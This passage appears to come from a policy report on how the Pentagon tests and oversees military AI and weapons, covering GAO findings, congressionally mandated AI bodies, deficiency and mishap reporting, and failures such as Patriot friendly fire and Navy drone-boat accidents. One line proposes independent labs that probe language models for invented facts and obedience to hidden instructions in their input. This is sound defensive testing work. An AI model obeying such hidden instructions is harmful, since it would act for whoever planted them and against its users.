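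Readers disagree about the policy direction the memorandum sets. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a shift towards caution by an administration that had earlier given companies relative freedom. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks it continues Biden's policy more than it changes it, but doubts that the administration will carry out the responsible parts. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards.

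Nguyen also notes that the new approach brings testing in-house. That has practical advantages, because military testers can use classified data and enforce their demands through contracts. But the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so its director, though independent of any particular AI programme, still answers to the Secretary, who wants AI fielded quickly.

### What GAO learned from ten AI projects

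GAO's October 2026 study describes how some teams were handling these responsibilities. GAO surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the special operations and cyber commands. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

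GAO compared the projects with six "tenets" of responsible AI that the deputy secretary set out in 2021. Four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, while the other seven said somebody would. Six teams had identified risks in operational use. The other four may have looked for risks and found none, or may not have looked.

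Every component had, however, taken at least one step towards governing its project, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction. A team that ignored them was going against what the department had signalled it wanted, but was not breaking a binding rule.

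Ten cases can show that a gap exists but not how common it is, and GAO warned against generalising from its sample. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had drawn its ten cases at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The survey recorded what officials knew about their projects, not how well the AI worked. It ended before the January strategy and Memorandum 11, so it cannot show how either affected testing.

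The findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI division, including an AI ethicist, and the division had filled three by February 2026. Officials thought it was unlikely to fill more during its restructuring. Kane and Chaudhry report that the division began developing clearer testing processes in the spring of 2026 and then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

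The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that four components had problems during that time which they thought collaboration would have eased. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty getting information about other components' practices while building its own oversight system. The Marine Corps lacked access to the responsible AI tools on classified systems, where much of the riskiest military AI is likely to run.

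The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. GAO recommended writing a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both but had carried out neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

### The three bodies Congress ordered

In December 2025 Congress ordered the department to create three new AI bodies. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a task force on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting live systems. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a committee to prepare for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence.

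| Body | Deadline to create it | Led by | Work due | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model assessment team (1533) | 1 June 2026 | Chief Digital and AI Officer | Framework by 1 June 2027; major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 | 31 December 2030 |
| Sandbox task force (1534) | 1 April 2026 | Chief Digital and AI Officer | Briefing to Congress by 1 August 2026 | 1 January 2030 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (1535) | 1 April 2026 | Deputy secretary and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Report by 31 January 2027, with a public version | 31 December 2027 |

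None of the three existed by 18 August 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the department's plans for the steering committee. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the committee by 30 June, but noted that the department has no duty to announce its creation, so it could have met unnoticed. The assessment team would be harder to set up unnoticed, because the Secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of creating it.

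The assessment team matters most for testing, and its membership is a weakness. Section 1533 reserves seats for the services' acquisition executives, the under secretary for research and engineering, and many information and AI officers. It names neither the testing office nor the service test agencies, although the Secretary may add them. Independent testers therefore have no guaranteed part in writing the standards, unlike the people who buy AI. The section also requires the team to write procedures for using other agencies' assessments, which could give the Commerce Department's centre a role.

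Congress also let the team choose the performance standards. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since numbers in a statute could soon be out of date, but they worry about the timetable. The final deadline is two years after the act became law, and a developer that replaces its model every three months would go through eight generations in that time.

Only "major" systems must undergo the assessment. To count as major, a system must, among other conditions, be used by at least 500 people in the department each year, so software that proposes targets to 300 analysts would be exempt. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The number of users is a poor measure of the harm a targeting system could do, though it is a sensible way to choose which office software to examine first.

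Congress gave some cyber testers firmer protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1507, which requires the Secretary to send Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber assessment teams that support operational tests. The summary lists no equivalent protection for people who test AI.

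### Should outside laboratories do the testing?

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing centres in universities and federally funded research centres. The testing centres would compare target-recognition software with human analysts on classified data, as the 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven. They would try to make language models invent facts or follow instructions hidden in their input, and repeat the tests on each new version. They would also study how carefully people check AI suggestions at wartime speed. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, which would give each of 50 reviewers three minutes per decision if they divided the work equally.

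The idea is fairly practical because MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already evaluate classified systems. A shared centre could also reduce the repetition that Courtney describes. If all the services trusted one laboratory's tests of a basic model, each could focus on testing it in the ship, aircraft or headquarters that will use it. The 2025 act already requires a defence AI institute at a university, but that institute is meant for research and training, not routine evaluation.

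Funding is the difficult part. The Institute for Defense Analyses was not protected from Hegseth's 2025 order by being outside the Pentagon, and a new centre that depended on a Pentagon contract would be just as exposed. Kane and Chaudhry ask Congress to fund the centres and require reports on the results, which would help if the money came in a separate budget line and the reports went directly to its committees. Laboratories that also build military technology would need a rule against testing their own work, like the one that already applies to contractors in operational tests.

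A centre would also need access to the models. Like an Air Force programme office, an outside laboratory cannot make a company reveal its training data unless the purchase contract gives it that right. Staffing would take time too, because staff would need security clearances, which Kane and Chaudhry say take most of a year.

As an interim step inside the Pentagon, they also propose an official "pace-setting project", the strategy's label for its seven priority AI efforts. Someone from the Responsible AI division would lead it and build up staff, computing power, data and evaluation. The project would get regular attention from the under secretary and access to the Barrier Removal Board. But it would also put evaluation under the official in charge of removing barriers to adoption, so it could supply capacity but not much independence, which makes the outside centres the better part of the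 proposal.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's leaders argue that delay is a military danger. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of a speech, quotes Hegseth as saying the department now treats barriers such as testing rules as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". If models improve every few months, an army that spends a year testing one may go to war with software worse than its enemy's.

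Even critics such as Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many non-statutory barriers long overdue. A newer model may also be safer than the one it replaces, and holding back an upgrade that fixes a known fault does not make troops safer.

The strategy's substitute for long tests is to give operators the AI, collect their feedback within days and update the software quickly. This works when users can see the mistakes, as when a clerk compares a language model's summary of a contract with the original. But an analyst who accepts a wrong target may never learn of the error if nobody visits the building after the strike. Targeting software therefore needs a test in which somebody already knows the right answers.

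Memorandum 11 adds that commanders remain accountable for how they use AI. Horowitz agrees with this principle and says experts from both parties have argued for it for years. But a commander can fairly answer only for risks that someone has measured and explained. If the department accepts a vendor's benchmark without checking it, the commander is accountable for a system whose performance nobody in the military has verified.

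The department's evidence of success so far is more about use than performance. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported that use had risen to nearly 19 times its earlier level, with adoption still below half. That increase does not show how often the AI's answers were right. Better evidence should have come from the pace-setting projects, which were due to give users their first demonstrations by July, six months after the January strategy. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed that deadline and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August.

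## How does a fault found by testers reach the people who decide?

A report of a fault that testers find in a major weapon usually goes through seven steps before it reaches Congress, and it can stall at any of them. Suppose that during its operational test, the Army's vehicle-spotting drone flies over a civilian lorry loaded with pipes. Its classifier, the software that identifies types of object, labels the lorry a missile launcher. The operator looks at the picture, doubts the label and does not fire.

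### From the incident to a deficiency report

When someone notices an error, a data collector on the test team writes a test incident report describing the conditions, what the equipment did and how the crew responded. The error is fairly easy to notice on a test range, because the team knows where the lorry is and what it carries. It is harder to notice if the wrong label lasts two seconds, or if the crew has seen so many false launchers that it dismisses them without comment.

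Faults can go unreported, as the F-35 fighter shows. When its mission software becomes unstable, the pilot may have to reset it in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the testing office's fiscal 2025 entry on the fighter, the maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have historically underreported them after landing. The fighter's reliability figures therefore do not reflect how unstable the software is. The office has recommended automatic recording in four consecutive annual reports.

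Next, a scoring conference classifies the incident. In the Army, people from the programme office, the future users and the independent evaluators typically go through the incident reports together and decide which ones to charge against the equipment. *Failure scoring Procedure*, part of an old Army equipment specification, sets out the method as a series of yes-or-no questions. If the crew replaced a part on schedule before it failed, the scorers do not charge a failure. Otherwise, they ask whether the malfunction happened because someone did not follow the prescribed procedure.

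The report about the lorry could easily stall at that question. Suppose the drone's manual tells operators to stay below 1,000 metres, and this one was at 1,200. The programme office can blame operator error for the lorry being labelled a launcher. The evaluators can answer that soldiers under fire will fly at 1,200 metres whatever the manual says. Both accounts are accurate, but the choice between them changes the test result. If the classifier saw 300 lorries and mislabelled six, its error rate was 2 per cent. If the conference blames the operators for four of the six, the rate falls to 0.7 per cent, and a programme with a limit of 1 per cent appears to have met it.

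Scorers may also revise the figures later. Some Army specifications let the conference remove a failure from the adjusted totals once its members agreed that a modification would have prevented it. This is reasonable when engineers have replaced a cracked bracket with a thicker one. But engineers usually modify a classifier by retraining it, which can introduce new errors, so the failure should stay in the totals until testers have tried the new version.

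Scoring determines how a fault counts in the test statistics, but to get the fault repaired, somebody must also file a deficiency report and grade it. Category I is roughly for faults that could kill or badly injure people, destroy equipment or seriously limit a unit's ability to fight. Category II is for the rest. The false launcher is hard to grade because the wrong label didn't hurt anyone by itself. An engineer might choose Category II because a person has to approve every shot. An evaluator who has watched tired operators accept one suggestion after another would have good reason to choose Category I.

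### From the review board to Congress

The report then goes to a corrective-action board, where the programme's engineers and managers review open faults, usually with testers and users present. The board can order a repair, put it off to a later release, ask for more evidence or close the report. It can also support a change of grade, which new evidence sometimes justifies, for instance if the unit has found a dependable way to work around the fault. But moving a report from Category I to Category II improves a programme's statistics as much as a repair does and costs much less.

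Engineers may also close a report because they cannot reproduce the fault. To reproduce the false launcher, they would need the same image, the same version of the model and the same settings. If the test team saved only a description of the event, the engineers might have to give up.

If the fault stays in the drone, a named official has to accept the remaining risk. Under the Pentagon's usual system-safety practice, engineers rate the risk by combining the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood, and more senior officials must sign for higher risks. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, while a high one goes to the service's acquisition chief. The signature records who knew about the fault. However, these officials all belong to the organisation that is buying the weapon, and the likelihood may be little better than a guess. An error that occurs once in 300 sightings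 may look rare, but a unit watching a road with 3,000 lorries a day would see about ten false launchers daily.

The service test agency reports separately, to the head of its service. It has to summarise hundreds of incidents, so the lorry may be counted only in a false-alarm rate. The testing office can read the original incident report before writing its own report for the Secretary and Congress. If the drone is not on the oversight list, the findings may never be reported outside the Army. The list was already much shorter by November 2025, when, as GAO notes, the Secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight as part of a wider reform of weapons buying.

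### What the F-35's reports changed

The F-35's recent record shows what happens when fault reports do get through.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | The testing office reports on the fighter's initial operational test |
| February 2024 | Testers halt operational testing of a new software version, 30R08 |
| March 2024 | The Pentagon approves full-rate production |
| October 2024 | Testers allow limited testing of 30R08 to resume |
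| October 2024 to September 2025 | Testers write 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them Category I |
| September 2025 | Dedicated operational testing of 30R08 begins |

A joint American, British and Australian test team ordered the halt. Janes (2025) reported that the team cited poor stability and four Category I deficiencies. The halt kept the testers from spending a full trial on software that was not ready. The programme had planned three versions of 30R08 but needed at least 13. Many of the 17 later reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier software, which DOT&E took as a sign that the developers were not properly retesting old functions after each change.

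The fault reports had less influence on production. Defense Daily says the office's February 2024 report found serious shortcomings, but the Pentagon still approved full-rate production on 12 March. By the end of September 2025 the manufacturer had delivered 158 F-35s with the fighter's newest computers, but none that the US services had received was capable of combat.

In Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has 'Eliminated' More Than 20 'Readiness Degraders'*, the F-35 programme office complained that an earlier annual report by the testers had listed shortcomings "without adequately addressing the corrective actions" and said that it had responded to every observation. The complaint is fair insofar as a list of faults shows little about progress in fixing them. But a response may be a plan, a disagreement or a new grade for the fault rather than a repair.

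The published counts cannot settle the argument, because the testing office's entry gives the number of new reports but not how many were open or how many had changed category. Suppose a programme starts the year with ten open Category I reports, gains six and ends with nine. It may have repaired seven faults, or repaired none and moved seven to Category II. To tell which happened, a reader needs the history of each report, including who changed its category and on what evidence.

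Other records suggest that the programme tolerates much unfinished work. GAO reported in 2025 that Lockheed Martin had delivered every lot of F-35s with major variances, or departures from the contract's requirements, and that many of these variances were still unresolved. DOT&E found in its previous year's entry that people in the field were still discovering manufacturing faults that acceptance checks should have caught.

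### When a fielded fault counts as a mishap

If the Army accepts the risk and fields the drone, how much attention the fault then gets depends mostly on how much harm it does. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), last changed in June 2019. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, which has entries as recent as August 2026, still lists that edition as current.

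Parts of the Pentagon's June 2011 instruction are out of date. Under the instruction, units must notify Joint Forces Command within 48 hours of a friendly-fire incident, but the Pentagon closed that command in August 2011. The instruction's dollar limits are also lower than the ones the Naval Safety Command publishes.

| Class | Death or injury | Damage, 2011 instruction | Damage, newer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
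| A | Death or permanent total disability | $2 million or more | $2.5 million or more |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people admitted to hospital | $500,000 or more | $600,000 or more |
| C | Injury or illness that costs at least a day's work | $50,000 or more | $60,000 or more |
| D | Other recordable injury or illness | $20,000 or more | $25,000 or more |

The Navy adds a Class E for anything smaller. Destroying a crewed aircraft is a Class A mishap whatever it cost. This rule excludes drones under 1,320 pounds, so a $300,000 drone of that size crashing in an empty field is a Class C mishap. The instruction contradicts itself about larger drones. Its definition of Class A includes a destroyed drone above that weight, but another glossary entry excludes all uncrewed aircraft unless the cost or injuries are high enough.

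If an operator in the field sees the false launcher and rejects it, the event doesn't meet these definitions. Under the instruction, the unit should "consider" treating it as a near miss, following whatever guidance its own service has. A near miss gives the Army a chance to learn about a fault in the classifier before it causes harm, but the department-wide rule doesn't require anyone to record it.

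If the operator fires during an exercise and kills the lorry's driver, the event is a Class A mishap. In combat, the classification is less clear. Under the instruction's flow chart, an event is not a mishap if its outcome was intended. The operator intended to destroy the vehicle, but only because the software had identified it as a launcher, so a safety officer could defend either classification.

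If the lorry belongs to an allied army, the strike is friendly fire, and the instruction requires both a safety investigation and a legal one. A strike on a civilian driver with no connection to American or friendly forces is outside that definition. The command may well investigate the driver's death under other rules, but those investigators would not necessarily send their findings to the people who track equipment faults.

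### Why one accident gets two investigations

A safety investigation is meant only to prevent future mishaps, while a legal investigation collects evidence for lawsuits, claims, discipline and public release. The department requires a legal investigation for most on-duty Class A mishaps and when it expects litigation, disciplinary action or strong public interest. The same people may not conduct both investigations. Safety investigators must share factual material with the legal team but withhold anything privileged, which the department protects from release and from use in court or for discipline.

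The split exists because witnesses have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose the operator approved the launcher label without looking at the picture. Investigators need to know that, because the remedy might be a slower approval screen rather than a better classifier. But an operator who expects admitting this to end their career may claim to have checked carefully.

Safety investigators can therefore promise a witness confidentiality, but only when they need to do so to get the witness's cooperation, and they must make the promise explicitly and record it. The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025) says Air Force investigators must tell interviewees that the service does not use privileged information as evidence for punishment. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) forbids commanders to use a safety report even to decide whether to open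 a legal investigation. Under a U.S. Air Force (2024) policy, safety investigations take priority over other investigations of the same mishap unless somebody suspects that a crime caused it.

The privilege greatly limits what the public can learn because it protects witness statements as well as the investigators' findings, their view of the causes and their recommendations. The public can get facts such as raw flight-recorder data, and a statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2254* provides for releasing some of these facts before the final accident report. But the public may never see the safety investigators' explanation of them. After an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in 2023, for example, the public report attributed the crash to a fractured gear, while the internal report compared the fracture to seven earlier gear failures, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up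 summaries of three years of safety investigations* (2025).

A service's safety centre can release a report after removing the date, the place, the names and anything else that identifies the event. It is not allowed to do so if publicity has made the accident recognisable even without those details. Findings more than 30 years old can be released if the service decides that this would do no damage.

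The case for protecting witnesses is strong, but it is weaker for engineering conclusions, because investigators can examine a cracked gear or a mislabelled image without promising anyone confidentiality. Investigators may write more frankly if lawyers can't quote them, but outsiders then can't easily check whether two accidents had the same cause.

### Ways around the chain

Members of Congress can ask for what the normal reports leave out, but the privilege limits them too. Under a 1989 agreement, only the chairman and the senior minority member of each armed services committee may read a privileged safety report. They must request it personally and read it during a briefing, and they may not share it with other members or staff.

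To widen that access, Senator Warren added a provision to the committee report accompanying the defence act of December 2025, Defense One reported. It asks the Pentagon's Joint Safety Council and the services to provide, by 1 April 2026, executive summaries of safety investigations from January 2022 to July 2025, along with any corrective actions. The summaries go to the Senate committee, of which she is an ordinary member. Committee reports are not legally binding, but the Pentagon seldom ignores a committee that controls its budget. Earlier in 2025, according to *Lawmakers Push for Osprey Safety Report to Be Added* (2025), Representatives Emmer and Grothman had tried to use the defence spending bill to get the results of safety investigations into every crash of the Air Force's version of the Osprey.

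GAO can investigate without waiting for the testing office or a complaint. It can compare a programme's claims with its records and publish what it finds, but it cannot order a repair. As of March 2026 the department had implemented 14 of GAO's recommendations on keeping the F-35 fleet in service and had not acted on 32.

The inspectors general of the department and the services take complaints directly from soldiers, civilians and contractors' employees. They are best suited to investigating misconduct. If a manager deleted the incident report about the lorry, an inspector general could interview people and collect the records. But if the manager kept the report and argued that the fault belonged in Category II, the inspector general would face a technical dispute in which neither side had broken a rule.

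Whistleblower law has a similar limit. Section 1034 of Title 10 protects service members who communicate lawfully with a member of Congress or an inspector general, and it forbids reprisals against those who report wrongdoing. Other laws cover civilian staff and contractors' employees. The protected subjects include violations of law, gross mismanagement, and substantial and specific dangers to public safety. A tester who believes that a classifier will get civilians killed has a reasonable claim to be reporting such a danger, but that claim is easier to make with evidence of physical damage, such as a photograph of a burned-out lorry, than with an error rate.

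Test results are often classified, so testers can lawfully share them only with people cleared to receive them, which normally excludes the press. The law also mostly helps testers after a reprisal, when they may already have lost a post or a promotion. Colonel Burton's complaints about the Bradley helped change the tests because a group in Congress already wanted to hear them. A tester who doubts one software version may struggle to find a willing audience before the next version replaces it.

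### What the forms miss about AI

The Army's general rule on testing, *Test and Evaluation Policy* (2018), is older than the language models the military now uses, and the mishap instruction is older still. Both come from a time when an investigator could learn most of what there was to know about a piece of equipment from its name and serial number. Now two drones with consecutive serial numbers can run different models, and the model on a single drone can change within a week.

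An investigator needs to know exactly which version of the model had the fault. The F-35's 30R08 software went through at least 13 versions and lost functions that had worked before, so a report that named only "30R08" would have been little help to the software's developers. The problem is worse when a company runs the model on its own servers and can change it without the user noticing.

The investigator also needs the input. For the lorry, that means the camera settings and the original image, before anyone compressed it for a report. For a language model, it means the prompt, which includes the user's question, any hidden instructions from the developer, the documents the software looked up and the earlier conversation. Even with all of these, the model may answer differently the second time, because many language models choose their words partly at random. If a board closes a report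 because engineers "could not reproduce" the fault, the fault may still occur once in 50 attempts.

Only automatic logs can capture most of this, and somebody has to design them into the system. The F-35 doesn't log its pilots' resets, even though it costs far more than the Army's drone. A small drone might transmit the label "launcher" but discard the image and the software's estimate that the object was almost as likely to be a lorry. If the drone then crashes and burns, nobody can recover them.

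Another gap is that the instruction has no mishap category for software. Its categories are aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicle, ground and afloat. It does require data on human error, in a format that the services share. If a classifier wrongly identifies an object as a launcher and an operator approves the identification, the form has an obvious place to record the operator's mistake but no standard place to record the classifier's. Anyone who later searched the records for AI faults would probably miss the event.

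The safety privilege can also leave a contractor with only part of the explanation. A contractor may see privileged findings after signing a non-disclosure agreement, but may not see confidential witness statements unless it is directly supporting the investigation. The company that trained the classifier might receive the image of the lorry without learning why the operator believed the label. It could then improve the software's accuracy without changing the screen that made the label look certain.

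Language models produce errors that people may not recognise as faults. Suppose a model reads the day's reports and writes that a lorry is "probably supporting a missile unit". If the model is wrong, the error looks much like a human analyst's mistaken opinion. An officer who disagrees will probably just cross the sentence out, as with a junior colleague's draft. Soldiers file incident reports when equipment breaks, but few would think to file one about a mistake in a written assessment.

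## What do past failures show about warnings that were missed or buried?

American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The system had been making the same kind of mistake in tests and exercises for about ten years. The case is unusually well documented because two governments and a Pentagon advisory panel investigated it, and an Army researcher later reviewed 20 years of test reports. The recent failures of drone boats, small drones and an Army network became public mostly through leaks, so fewer facts about them are well established.

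### How Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles

Patriot's radar tracks an object, its computer classifies the object by its flight path and other features, and a symbol appears on the operator's screen. In 2003 the batteries ran largely automatically. They were deployed to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

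Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry, called those criteria very broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than on the known threat from Iraq.

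The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The Tornado's transponder didn't answer, probably because it had lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The battery's crew couldn't try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.

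According to the British account, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007) puts it at under ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Two days later a Patriot radar misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy. The pilot thought an Iraqi system was tracking him and fired a missile at the battery, but nobody died.

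On 2 April a battery in central Iraq reported a Navy F/A-18 to its command centre as an incoming missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the command centre also labelled the track a missile, and that seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading for its own position. Each report made everyone more confident, although all the reports were of the same aircraft. The centre ordered two missiles fired, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

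The second battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery mislabels one aircraft in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would mislabel the same aircraft one time in a million. If the same software makes the same mistake at both sites, both will mislabel it nearly one time in 1,000. Shared software is a likely reason for the error but not an established one, because Central Command, which ran the war, did not explain in its summary why the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile.

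### Ten years of earlier signs

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) and the CBS News *60 Minutes* investigation *The Patriot Flawed?*, both news reports from the time, describe what the Pentagon already knew.

| When | What people saw | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | In joint tests, communications problems make it hard for air-defence units to tell friend from foe | Government Executive |
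| 1996 | A Pentagon report records "very high" levels of friendly fire in tests earlier in the decade | CBS News |
| 1997, 2000 and 2002 | Patriots with simulated missiles engage friendly aircraft in exercises, and in one case would have destroyed four F-16s | CBS News |
| March 2003 | Batteries in several parts of the war zone track ballistic missiles that do not exist | CBS News |

Philip Coyle, who ran the testing office from 1994 to 2001, told CBS that the Patriot batteries would have shot down friendly aircraft in those tests if their missiles had been real. In an official report in 1995, eight years before the war, he traced some of the trouble to the services' use of different message formats and different methods of matching radar tracks. Unlike the Bradley's trials, which Army officials had softened, the Patriot's trials revealed the danger.

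In 2004, the Army's air-defence commander asked a team that included Hawley to explain how the shootdowns had become almost inevitable. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the computer misclassifying aircraft. Later software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the information never became part of the operators' training or tactics. Either nobody told the users, or they were told and did little about it.

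The Army drilled its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Patriot's developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested that assumption. The operators had learned to believe that the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so each side was relying on the other as the safeguard.

Hawley also explains why the fault reports had so little effect. Army testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the weapon's performance. When a crew made a mistake in a trial, evaluators tended to call it a training problem to be fixed later, and most of these problems were not fixed. A programme manager has to produce a plan for correcting a hardware fault, and an independent evaluator tracks its progress. But the evaluator believed it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands in charge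 of training, so those commands could read about a problem without acting on it.

Hawley specializes in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, so he had an interest in showing that his field mattered. But he also blames his own profession. He reviewed its Patriot assessments back to the mid-1980s and concluded that none of them covered whether operators could still supervise such an automated system.

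### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three shortfalls in Patriot's performance in the war. First, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly. This was "not exactly a surprise" because training exercises had shown the same thing, and the panel was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Second, air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield. Third, Patriot operated automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with nine enemy missiles to engage and 41,000 coalition flights.

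American Patriot batteries fired on only 11 targets, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the shots. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in 20,000, testers would have needed about 60,000 trials without a failure. They needed far fewer to learn that the danger existed, because friendly-fire errors kept turning up in ordinary exercises.

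The board also called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and destroyed at least eight. A crew that stopped to question every symbol might have let a missile through. The automatic setting was therefore defensible against the enemy Patriot was designed to fight, but much harder to defend when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

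The American and British governments emphasized different causes of the Tornado's loss. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the transponder had failed but listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, IFF procedures, and the battery's isolation. A reader of only the American release might have thought that a better transponder would solve the problem.

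Officials were slow to publish what the investigations found. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, gave Parliament the summary of the British inquiry 14 months after the accident. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 because its commander had asked for a review. The command's spokeswoman did not know what the review had concluded. The Defense Science Board finished its work in June 2004 and kept its full report classified. SpaceNews reported that the public summary went online the following March.

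### What changed after the deaths

The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every crew test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

In the United States, Army analysts recommended within months that crews operate Patriot manually and avoid leaving batteries to work alone. The Army then wrote new software and tried a larger command post, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. Hawley reports that when soldiers tested this arrangement in about 2006, friendly-fire errors and the conditions behind them were "all-too-frequent". His team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the software, with repairs to follow. The request for that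 release mostly left out the problems with operators and training.

The Army improved some of its training and evaluation afterwards. But the pattern of the 1990s had recurred after three deaths and several investigations, because the commands responsible for training still had no duty to respond to test reports.

Other systems make similar mistakes. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes how a Navy ship destroyed one friendly jet over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed another.

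### The drone boats

On 20 August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents in Navy tests of autonomous boats made by two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. In July, off California, one company's boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, the other company's boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. Rescuers reached the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention. The capsizing appears to be the towing accident that Bateman and Manson later described.

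Reuters checked videos of the collision with two sources and against images of the coast and the boat, so the event is not in doubt, but its cause is less certain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

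Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of a May 2025 exercise in which the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running on software from Anduril, a defence technology company. The boats rejected their instructions and idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors alleged safety violations and misleading guidance from the company. They warned of "extreme risk to force" and possible deaths unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately.

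The published facts don't establish that the Navy ignored the sailors and nearly lost a captain as a result. After the July collision, the Pentagon unit that had bought the technology paused a contract with a different software supplier, L3Harris, so the later accidents may have been unrelated to Anduril's product. The Navy said it had handled the May exercise safely, and Anduril said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. No public account shows who received the sailors' report or whether the other test teams saw it.

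BlackSea was meanwhile building dozens of boats a month, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the company. When testers found a fault late, the Navy might already own boats that had it.

### Anduril's crashes and its reply

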